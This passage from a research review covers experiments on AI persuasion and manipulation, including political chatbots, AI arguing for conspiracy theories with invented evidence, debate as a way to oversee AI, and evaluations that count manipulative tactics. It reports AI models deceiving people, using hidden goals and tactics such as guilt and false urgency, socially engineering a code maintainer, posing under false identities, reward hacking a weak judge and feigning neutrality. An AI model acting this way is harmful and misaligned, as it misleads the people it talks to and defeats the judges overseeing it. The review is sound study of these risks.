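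| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Picking replies by their predicted effect (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Further training on persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, within chance | +4.9 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| Personal tailoring | +0.4 | — |

Post-training is the training developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text. The two versions of GPT-4o were the same size, but they differed in persuasiveness by more than Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The researchers also trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to estimate how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest estimate. This made a small open model about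 as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

Personal tailoring had surprisingly little effect on persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also age, party and other details. No method added more than 1 point. But even a model without this information could respond to what the participant wrote. Conversations moved people 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message from the same model, and some of that gain may come from answering a particular person's objections, which is tailoring in the ordinary sense. The result is also weak evidence about systems that can draw on months of someone's private chats.

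Models were most persuasive when told to use facts and evidence. This was one of eight strategies tested, which also included telling stories, recasting the issue in terms of the listener's moral values, and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader listens without judgement and swaps personal experiences. Moral recasting and deep canvassing did worse than the bare instruction "Be as persuasive as you can". PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes a separate experiment in which a bot presented the same facts in different ways. Opinions moved by 2.5 to 4 points on average, and the results contradicted the predictions of theories of persuasion. Neither experiment tested guilt trips or threats, and the models may have told stories badly, so the results don't show that stories are unpersuasive.

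Strategies that produced more factual claims also tended to persuade more, with each extra claim associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasion across all their conditions. They did not vary that number directly, so something else about a fact-filled style could explain part of the association.

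### Persuasion and accuracy

The checking model rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate, but the share was lower in several of the most persuasive conditions. For example, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were rated accurate when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining the most persuasive settings would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. With those settings, the models made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. A participant would read about three times as many accurate claims (15.5 instead of 4.7) and about seven times as many inaccurate ones (6.6 instead of 0.9). It isn't obvious whether the participant would end up better informed.

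The falsehoods may be a by-product of making more claims, rather than what persuades people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary instruction to use facts. This is a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But they also found no sign across all the conditions that inaccurate claims helped, once they allowed for the total number of claims. If this is right, developers could remove many of the falsehoods without making a system much less persuasive. The system would be more honest but still very good at moving people towards whichever side it had been given.

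### AI against human experts

People can also put many facts into a conversation, but they type much more slowly than AI models. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. Three of the experiments covered ten British policy questions. Participants exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes without being told whether it was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

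The AI models moved opinions by about 12.9 points compared with the control group. Elite debaters, including four world champions, managed 8.3 points, the best performers from a persuasion tournament 7.2, professional canvassers 6.9, and ordinary members of the public 4.7. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves, had done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and look up what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. After this coaching they reached 9.7 points, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

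The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each. The AI models wrote 294 words and answered in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The models' factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants also rated the slower AI nearly 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, but only 6 or 7 points lower for how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation.

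This is good evidence that the AI models won by delivering more material, faster. It is less clear that the facts themselves were responsible, because the limit cut the words, the speed and the claims together. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. But the slowed-down AI still made about 12 claims per conversation and only tied with the coached debaters, who made four or five by the researchers' figures. People seem to have had some other strength that made up for making fewer claims.

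When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect.

### From opinions to donations

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by some of the same researchers, reports that AI conversations have sizeable effects on political behaviour. But Hackenburg and colleagues say that effects on attitudes and on actions can be uncorrelated, and that the fact-heavy conversations that change opinions most are less effective at moving people to political action.

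In their fourth experiment, they therefore gave the AI a narrower instruction, to share concrete facts about what a donation to Save the Children achieves. It competed against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity. After the conversation, participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

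Facts may not have been the only reason. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven methods the researchers asked about, including stirring emotions. The biggest gaps were in helping people plan when and how they would act, and in leading them from small commitments to larger ones. Skilled salespeople use both, and some philosophers would count the second as pressure. These ratings are hard to interpret, though, because people who have just given money may remember everything about a conversation as more effective.

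Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, objects that gifts of less than a pound may be weak evidence about real donations. About four and a half months later, when the same people received another £1 to divide, neither the AI nor the canvassers still had any detectable effect on what they gave.

### Does hiding the aim help?

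A field experiment by Kalla (2026) suggests that concealment doesn't make AI more persuasive. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, a chatbot that hid its purpose did much worse than one that argued openly. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group spent eight weeks using a chatbot that, without telling them, argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

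The stealthy chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

The two groups differed in other ways, so this doesn't show that concealment weakens an argument. The open conversation was entirely about the policy, while the stealthy chatbot could bring it up only when the conversation allowed, which may not be often when people are asking about recipes and spreadsheets. If the policy came up with only one person in ten, and each of them changed their views as much as people did after an open conversation, the average shift would be 0.036 standard deviations, almost exactly what Kalla found. The people in the open conversation were also taking part in a debate, while the others were doing something else.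 And the open conversation came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade.

To test whether knowing a chatbot's aim changes how persuasive it is, experimenters could give everyone the same conversation and tell a random half beforehand what the chatbot was trying to do. Kalla's experiment is more informative about how secrecy limits a chatbot's opportunity to argue. A chatbot can't keep bringing up economic policy without revealing its aim, and the amount of argument seems to matter a great deal.

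Other studies vary what people believe about who is talking to them. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment on more than 1,500 Americans in which labelling a message as written by an AI or a human expert did not change how persuasive it was, although most participants believed the label. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies of conversations in which a language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were chatting with another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many saw little point in trying to change an AI's opinion because they thought it was fixed. The topics were harmless, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, and people may argue harder about politics.

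An AI doesn't seem to need to pass as human to persuade. But telling people they are talking to an AI doesn't tell them what it is trying to get them to believe, and secrecy about that aim matters most on the hidden-influence account of manipulation.

### Outside the laboratory

*What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (AISI, 2026) brings together two years of AISI's research, with more than 80,000 participants. Its claim about experts applies only to short text conversations. It also describes an incident last summer in which a model working on a cybersecurity challenge used social engineering (tricks for getting people to let an attacker in) to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. AISI acknowledges that examples like this don't show how effective such influence is.

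Karthik Tadepalli is more sceptical, arguing in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that the experiments measure "easy-mode persuasion", because participants have already agreed to pay attention. He cites a campaign in the American midterm elections of November 2026 that sent voters text messages from AI chatbots. Only 1.7% replied. If the chatbot had moved everyone who replied by 10 points, the average shift among all the voters it texted would have been 0.17 points.

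Some of Tadepalli's other evidence is weaker. He notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. But polls miss for many reasons, and advertisements differ from conversations. He also says that the foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject reached almost no real audience, which suggests that they failed before their arguments had much chance to work.

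Reaching people also costs money. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites an estimate that, with this expense included, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is useful to a campaign but modest. AI compares more favourably with advertising when people do listen. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

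Linch also trusts the apparent lack of real-world effects more than the experiments, and guesses that AI is between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion in the broad sense. But he gives a reason why experiments may underestimate what models can do. OpenAI had people rate GPT-4o's arguments against those that users post on a Reddit debating forum, and the model ranked at about the 78th percentile. When researchers in Zurich secretly ran the same model on the forum itself, it reached the 98th percentile for changing users' minds. Its accounts posed as, among others, a rape victim and a trauma counsellor.

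The two percentiles measure different things, so the false identities may not explain the gap. Even so, ethics committees rarely let experimenters tell such lies, so most of the evidence about AI persuasion comes from studies without them. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied how exploiting biases and emotional vulnerabilities affects decisions about purchases and personal conflicts, but they had only 233 participants. Giving information is the most persuasive of the methods that researchers have compared on a large scale, though those comparisons mostly involved strangers discussing policy. A chatbot that someone has confided in for a year may have other ways to influence them.

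### Information as a means of manipulation

Even if conversational AI persuades mainly by giving information, its persuasion isn't necessarily honest. Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible reasons why making more claims persuades people. Each claim may add a little to the case. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular listener. Or people may take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing them.

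The first two are compatible with rational persuasion. The third is closer to a trick, at least if the speaker piles up claims to produce that impression. Counting the claims in a transcript wouldn't show which was happening. Participants in the 2026 experiments could hardly tell good information from bad. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) likewise found no consistent advantage for the truth when models were free to lie. But opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade quickly, and the AI models' effects lasted at least as well as those of the slower human persuaders.

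If the first explanation is right, and every participant who changed their mind did so by weighing accurate reasons, then the AI did not manipulate anyone under an account that defines manipulation as bypassing reason. But the researchers told each model which side to argue for, and could have told it to argue for the other. The model could inform people about one side and leave them with a poor understanding of the whole issue, like the salesman who shows a buyer only the best three of a kettle's ten ratings.

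The system that picks replies by their predicted effect comes even closer to Klenk's description of a manipulator. It sends the draft predicted to persuade the listener most, whether or not that draft gives the best reasons. In the open models, choosing replies this way added about one factual claim per conversation, which a reader of the transcripts might mistake for a slightly more thorough explanation. To find out what had changed, the reader would need to see the rejected drafts and their scores.

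## Whether misleading persuasion works by the same means as accurate persuasion

The political experiments mostly concerned policies, on which neither side is simply true, so they couldn't show whether an AI system persuades people of falsehoods in the same way as it persuades them of truths. Research on conspiracy theories gives a more direct test. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% and had not recovered two months later. (The main analyses covered 2,044 people, according to the corrected data that the researchers released in September 2026. The original paper gave the number as 2,190.)

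Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a science news briefing, reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true. But when an AI is both accurate and persuasive, we can't tell whether its accuracy is what persuades people. Testing that required having the AI argue for the conspiracy theories as well.

### The same conversation in both directions

In four experiments with 3,996 Americans, Costello and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned an AI to argue for a conspiracy theory ("bunking") or against it ("debunking"). Each participant named a theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it before and afterwards. Only people whose initial rating was between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale took part. The AI's prompts for the two conditions were otherwise the same, and in three of the experiments they allowed it to invent evidence. A fact-checking model rated 91% of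 the theories false and 2% true, so an AI that argued for one was nearly always misleading people.

One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence. Most participants' beliefs changed much less. The table below gives the average change in belief, in the direction the AI was arguing, for the models that usually followed their instructions.

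| Model | Arguing for the theory (points) | Arguing against it (points) | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

The truth had no consistent advantage unless the researchers asked for accuracy. Making more false claims didn't obviously help either. Gemini made them about twice as often as Claude and was less convincing. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but this fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that inaccurate claims added nothing to persuasiveness after controlling for the total number of claims.

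In the first two experiments, participants also preferred the AI that misled them. In the first, they rated it higher than the debunking AI for giving them new information (6.2 against 5.1 out of 10), making strong arguments and being collaborative, and they did not rate it as more biased. Their trust in AI also rose more. Costello and colleagues suggest that participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so an AI that argued for the theory agreed with them, while one that argued against it challenged their judgement. A case for a conspiracy may also seem more informative because it is more surprising.

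This preference may not extend to other models. When the researchers pooled all the conversations in which the AI had followed its instructions, a composite of the same ratings favoured debunking by 0.23 standard deviations. That is hard to reconcile with the first two experiments unless the ratings in the last two strongly favoured debunking.

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports an earlier experiment in which 1,192 people judged trivia and news headlines. Participants found deceptive explanations more persuasive than honest ones, and also more persuasive than a false verdict with no explanation.

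### Where the two came apart

Misleading and accurate persuasion differed most clearly when Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The model remained about as good at talking people out of conspiracy theories, but its effect when arguing for them fell by roughly two-thirds.

In about 15% of these conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory. It often began by setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. In the others, it raised belief by nearly 8 points, 64% of its usual effect. Costello and colleagues attribute the overall drop in persuasion largely to the conversations in which the model didn't comply. By a rough calculation from their figures, those conversations account for a little under half of the drop, and the rest comes from the model having a weaker case when it tries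 to stick to the truth. The researchers treat this experiment as exploratory because they did not preregister it separately. The instruction also doesn't protect against someone who wants to mislead people, since they can leave it out of the prompt.

GPT-5.2 behaved as if it had such an instruction, even though its prompt allowed it to invent evidence. When told to argue for a theory, it did so in only 21% of conversations, argued against the theory in 62.5%, and openly refused in most of the rest. Belief in the theories fell by 14 points. The other three models in that experiment complied 88% to 97% of the time, so developers evidently can train a model to resist such requests but often haven't.

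The averages also hide differences in how many people changed their minds and by how much. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory shifted by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguing for a theory tended to persuade many people that it might have some truth to it, while arguing against it persuaded a smaller number to drop it almost completely.

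After each misleading conversation, a fresh copy of GPT-4o read the transcript and rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. The participant who had been 99% sure about the aircraft ended at 10%. The conditions were very favourable to correction, because it came within minutes and participants had just read a notice that the AI had probably told them falsehoods. In the last experiment, people who had heard the case against their theory kept their new opinion after a corrective conversation. But the correcting model was meant to rebut false claims, and it presumably had fewer to rebut in their conversations.

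Changing people's beliefs did not always change what they were willing to say in public. In the last experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22.2. When Claude and Grok argued for the theory, each raised private belief by more than 20 points, but the proportion who would share a supporting post rose by less than 9 points, which could be chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they post because sharing falsehoods can damage their reputation.

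Few of these differences would help someone during a conversation. A listener can tell how informative and friendly the AI seems, but in the first two experiments the misleading AI seemed more so. A fact-checker is needed to find out how many of the claims are false and to correct them afterwards. The larger shifts from debunking show up only when researchers compare hundreds of people. A refusal to promote a theory is obvious to whoever wrote the instructions, but the listener might see only an AI arguing against it. The sharing result is perhaps the only one listeners could use themselves. Someone who has come to believe a theory but wouldn't share it under their own name may have a doubt worth pursuing, although they may also be afraid of looking foolish.

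### What the listener already knows

The truth may have had no advantage in these experiments because everyone was undecided. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants first answered difficult questions, mostly in physics and probability, and said how confident they were. GPT-4.5 then argued for right or wrong answers.

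In the first conversation, participants discussed a question they felt very sure about. Across two experiments, when the AI disagreed with them, it persuaded them 84% of the time if it was right and 57% of the time if it was wrong. On the questions participants felt least sure about, being right no longer gave the AI an advantage. In the first experiment, it persuaded them 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. Presumably, people who are guessing lack the knowledge that helps confident, correct people resist a false argument.

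Experience with the AI helped participants only when they learned the correct answers. Without that feedback, an AI that had just been wrong four times in a row persuaded 89% of participants on the last question, compared with 90% for one that had been right four times. With feedback, the figures were 61% and 95%. Even participants who noticed that the AI was usually wrong couldn't tell that someone had told it to mislead them. They thought it about equally likely that it was making mistakes.

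People's accuracy can also fall overall even when arguments for the truth succeed more often than arguments for falsehoods. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about the disease. In some sessions a single AI adviser argued for an assigned answer. When it argued for the truth against a participant who was wrong, it succeeded 75% of the time. When it argued for a falsehood against a participant who was right, it succeeded 51% of the time. But participants started out right in 140 of these sessions and wrong in only 83, so the adviser moved them from a right answer to a wrong one 71 times and from a wrong answer to a right one 62 times. Their accuracy in these sessions fell from 62.8% to 58.7%.

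### Adding an opponent

In the other sessions, Rahman and colleagues had two AIs argue opposite sides, a setup called debate. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The judge only has to decide which side made the better case and doesn't need to know the answer.

A lone adviser defending a wrong answer can leave out whatever would expose it, and the judge may not think to ask about it. An opponent knows what is missing and has a reason to point it out. If the judge can check what the opponent points to, the side with the truth should usually have more evidence to show. The gambler in the earlier example lacked roughly this kind of opponent. Someone who wanted her to keep pulling the second arm would have shown her the payouts from the first.

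*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about short science-fiction stories that the AI advocates could read and the judges could not. Human judges chose the right one of two answers 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after questioning a single adviser, and 60% with no help. AI judges scored 76%, 54% and 48% in the same three conditions.

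Khan and colleagues also made the advocates more persuasive by generating up to 16 drafts of each argument and using the one that a model predicted would most convince the judge. Some of Hackenburg and colleagues' political chatbots picked their replies in much the same way. But in Khan and colleagues' debates, where both sides used the method on the same judge, AI judges became more accurate as the advocates became more persuasive. When the judges heard from only a single adviser, they became less accurate as that adviser became more persuasive.

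However, the advocates in the debates could quote from the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without this safeguard, an advocate for the wrong answer could have made up a different story in which that answer was correct.

Later experiments without such a tool also found that debate helped people, though less. Rahman and colleagues gave their debaters reference sources to cite, and participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgments about obscure scientific and technological developments. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it at about 50%. However, the debate group had started lower, and after the debate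 its members were still wrong more than 40% of the time on questions with two possible answers.

Debate can fail if the judge responds to style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI-written debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as professional jargon, faulty logic or extra length. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. The researchers kept only tricks that had swayed at least one AI judge, so a typical attempt might work less well, although a debater trained to win would also keep whatever worked.

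An opponent is also of little use if it knows no more than the judge, or if the judge doesn't check what it says. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one AI solve programming and logic problems, a second criticise the solution and a weaker one judge it. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models, where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge tested its objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, which tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit seems to come from the critic pointing out a flaw that the judge can confirm.

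These problems become more serious when developers train the debaters on the judge's verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve mathematics problems, rewarding it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its answer. On its own, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When they added a critic, which earned rewards by convincing the judge that solutions were wrong, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. But in early trials the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words, which also kept it from explaining some objections properly.

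### Misleading people with true claims

Evidence from conspiracy theories suggests that misleading and accurate persuasion take much the same form. Both work through long, fluent conversations full of apparent facts, and undecided listeners respond to both. But misleading persuasion depends more on false claims. Asking the persuader to be accurate reduced the effect of honest persuasion by almost nothing, but it reduced the effect of misleading persuasion by about a third, even when the persuader kept arguing for the theory.

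Most of the claims GPT-4o made when arguing for conspiracy theories were accurate, even when it was free to lie. In the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the conspiracy theory still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. Costello and colleagues think the model was selecting suggestive facts and omitting context, which fact-checkers would struggle to catch because they check one claim at a time.

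The accuracy experiment tests this only in part. Researchers told the model to argue for theories that were nearly all false using only accurate and truthful arguments, but about 6% of its claims for them were still false. The most accurate conversations may also have been persuasive for other reasons, such as involving more plausible theories. A better test would use questions with known answers and only verified facts. One AI would choose the facts that best supported a wrong answer, another would choose a representative set, and researchers would compare what people believed afterwards.

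The single advisers in Khan and colleagues' study come fairly close to the first of these, since the software verified their quotations. When such an adviser argued for a wrong answer and fooled a human judge, it was most often because the judge had failed to get it to produce the key passages. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) similarly reports that in an earlier study with human advisers, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. But the advisers in both studies could also make false claims about the passages they quoted, so neither study shows how far true claims alone would have misled the judges.

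## How evaluations of AI models label and measure manipulation

Fact-checking misses guilt trips and usually misses one-sided selections of true facts, so researchers have built evaluations of manipulation to catch some of these tactics. Each evaluation needs a definition of manipulation, a list of tactics that fit it, a judge to look for those tactics in transcripts, and a measure of how much the other person changed. The judge is usually another language model, because there are too many transcripts for people to read. Evaluators choose these parts differently, so the same reply can pass one evaluation and fail another.

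### Harm in the method and harm in the result

Google DeepMind's evaluation builds on a framework from El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues' *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024). They treat manipulation as the part of persuasion that deliberately undermines honesty, transparency and people's autonomy, and distinguish two kinds of harm it can cause. Process harm lies in the method, so a chatbot that tries to bypass someone's judgement wrongs them even if they ignore it. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and leaves the person worse off. A chatbot that uses an invented statistic to frighten a man into quitting smoking causes process harm but probably no outcome harm.

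Evaluators measure process harm by how often a model uses manipulative tactics (its propensity), and estimate outcome harm from how far its messages change what people believe or do (its efficacy). *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* gives two reasons to count tactics as well as results: a developer can record a model's behaviour before releasing it, and if tactics turned out to predict influence, counting them would give early warning with little effort. The European Union's AI Act relies more on outcomes, since it prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Experimenters can't ethically cause significant harm, so they look for small changes of mind and treat them as a sign of what a model might do elsewhere.

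Some definitions of manipulation are hard to use for counting cases. For example, to apply the International AI Safety Report's definition, evaluators would have to find out how aware the person was of the influence and how well they understood it, which a transcript rarely shows.

### Google DeepMind's experiments

The Google DeepMind researchers ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a 0–100 scale, exchanged at least five messages with Gemini 3 Pro, and then gave their opinion again. In the policy experiments they discussed questions such as whether police should use live facial recognition. In finance they divided an imaginary sum between two invented funds, one safe and one risky. In health they chose between two invented food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer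 side effects.

A third of the participants talked to a version of Gemini that had a secret goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. Another third talked to a version that had a secret goal but was not told to use those tactics. The researchers told this version not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. The rest turned over cards with short arguments that also favoured one side, instead of talking to an AI.

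The table below gives the percentage of people who ended on the side that the AI or the cards favoured, among those who began on the opposite side.

| Domain | Cards | AI with a secret goal | AI with a secret goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In public policy and finance, both versions of the AI changed more minds than the cards did. In health, only the version instructed to use tactics did. Some people also acted on their new opinions. After talking about investments with the version that used tactics, 62% of participants staked part of a small bonus on their chosen strategy, compared with 52% of those who had read the cards. In public policy, 40% agreed to sign a petition, compared with 34%, but the AI had no clear effect on donations.

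The researchers report efficacy as an odds ratio against the cards, so the result depends on how persuasive the cards were. Among people who already leaned towards the favoured side, the version with tactics made 49% much more certain about investments and 59% much more certain about supplements. Yet the odds ratio was 4.76 for investments and only 1.04 for supplements, because the finance cards did the same for 17% of people and the health cards for 58%. The finance cards summarised analysts' views, while the health cards looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements. The researchers describe AI manipulation as highly effective in finance and least effective in health, but some of that difference comes from the cards.

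Efficacy is also a rough proxy for harm. Participants count the same whether Gemini talked them into the risky fund or out of it. Changes of mind caused by good arguments count too, which is why the researchers call the measure "persuasive" efficacy. An opinion counts as flipped only if it crosses the midpoint, so a move from 49 to 51 counts but a move from 10 to 45 does not.

Results from one country were a poor guide to results in another. Participants in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. In health and public policy, they were more likely than the others to commit to some action, but less likely to become much more certain of what they already thought.

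### More tactics without more influence

For the policy conversations, the researchers also had a language model look for eight tactics:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning some group of people
- casting doubt on other sources of information
- casting doubt on the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

It found at least one of them in 30.3% of replies from the version of Gemini instructed to use tactics and 8.8% of those from the other version.

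Despite this gap, the two versions did about equally well on all four policy outcomes. The researchers could have missed a small advantage, since a rough calculation from the numbers who changed sides suggests the extra tactics might have added anywhere from nothing to nine or ten percentage points. In finance and health, the version with instructions did better on three of eight outcomes, but the researchers didn't count the tactics it used there.

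Some tactics may even have been counterproductive. Conversations in which Gemini appealed to fear or guilt tended to change people's minds less, while those in which it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources tended to change them more. These are correlations from an exploratory analysis, and Gemini may have appealed to guilt because it was already failing to convince someone.

The reliability of the tactic count depends on the accuracy of the model that judges the text. On clear examples labelled by outside experts, the judging model was right 95% of the time. On harder examples, which an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time. The researchers then asked experts to label a few of the hard examples. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The experts'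 agreement was 0.15 with the judge and −0.046 with the ordinary raters. The researchers conclude that the judge is closer to expert opinion than ordinary raters are, but 0.15 is not far above chance.

Even so, the judge doesn't seem to label replies manipulative indiscriminately. It flagged 1.9% of replies in simulated conversations where Gemini simply helped someone reach a decision, compared with 22.3% when Gemini had a secret goal.

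By the researchers' own definitions, however, a low count of tactics doesn't show that a model avoided manipulation. They say that rational persuasion relies on transparent goals, and both versions of Gemini concealed theirs. More than nine in ten replies from the version without instructions contained none of the eight tactics, but all of them came from a model with a secret goal. On philosophical accounts that define manipulation as hidden influence, that secrecy alone could make the whole conversation manipulative.

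### Scoring what a model plans

In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to capture a model's aim by having the judge read the model's private notes as well as its replies. They tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios about shopping, careers, public controversies, emotional troubles and unclear rules. GPT-4o played the user in four-turn conversations. Before each reply, the tested model wrote notes on the user's state and how it planned to reach its goal, but the user saw only the reply. GPT-4o then scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 tactics.

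By reading the notes, a judge can label tactics that hardly anyone could identify from the replies. Eight of the 15 scoring rules refer to what the model wrote in its notes. One tactic the notes can reveal is "strategic sandbagging", Yue and colleagues' term for posing as neutral after privately settling on a conclusion. It was among the three most common tactics, along with insincere warmth and pretending to share the user's goals. Across the 13,000 conversations, the models never flatly denied the user's own experiences or stood by an error after the user had pointed it out.

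The test was designed to bring out manipulation. The prompt called the model a "dialogue-guiding AI", gave it a hidden target and a description of the user's weaknesses, and asked how it would reach the target. Because the model wrote the notes in response to a request for a strategy, they may not resemble what it would write in ordinary use. The judge was also told to be strict, to find as many tactics as possible, and to count even one extra sympathetic sentence if the notes showed a purpose behind it.

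An experiment with DeepSeek-V3.2 suggests that this is too strict. When Yue and colleagues told the model to be objective and complete and to respect the user's autonomy, its scores for emotional blackmail and for encouraging dependence each fell by more than a point, but its score for posing as neutral rose. They suggest that the model may only have become more cautious in its wording. If so, the judge was penalising it for following the instruction to be objective.

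The simulated users seemed to resist less when the models used more manipulation, with a correlation of −0.89 between the average scores. This is weak evidence of how people would react, because the same judge scored both the manipulation and the resistance, and the simulated users had been told to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the AI targeted one of their weaknesses.

Fourteen trained people also scored 1,680 conversations from six of the models. After Yue and colleagues adjusted for some people marking much more harshly than others, the human scores correlated with the judge's at 0.459, so each set of scores accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other. Yue and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that the judge is reliable. The correlation shows that the judge and the people were responding to some of the same things, but it is too weak to support confident verdicts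 on individual conversations.

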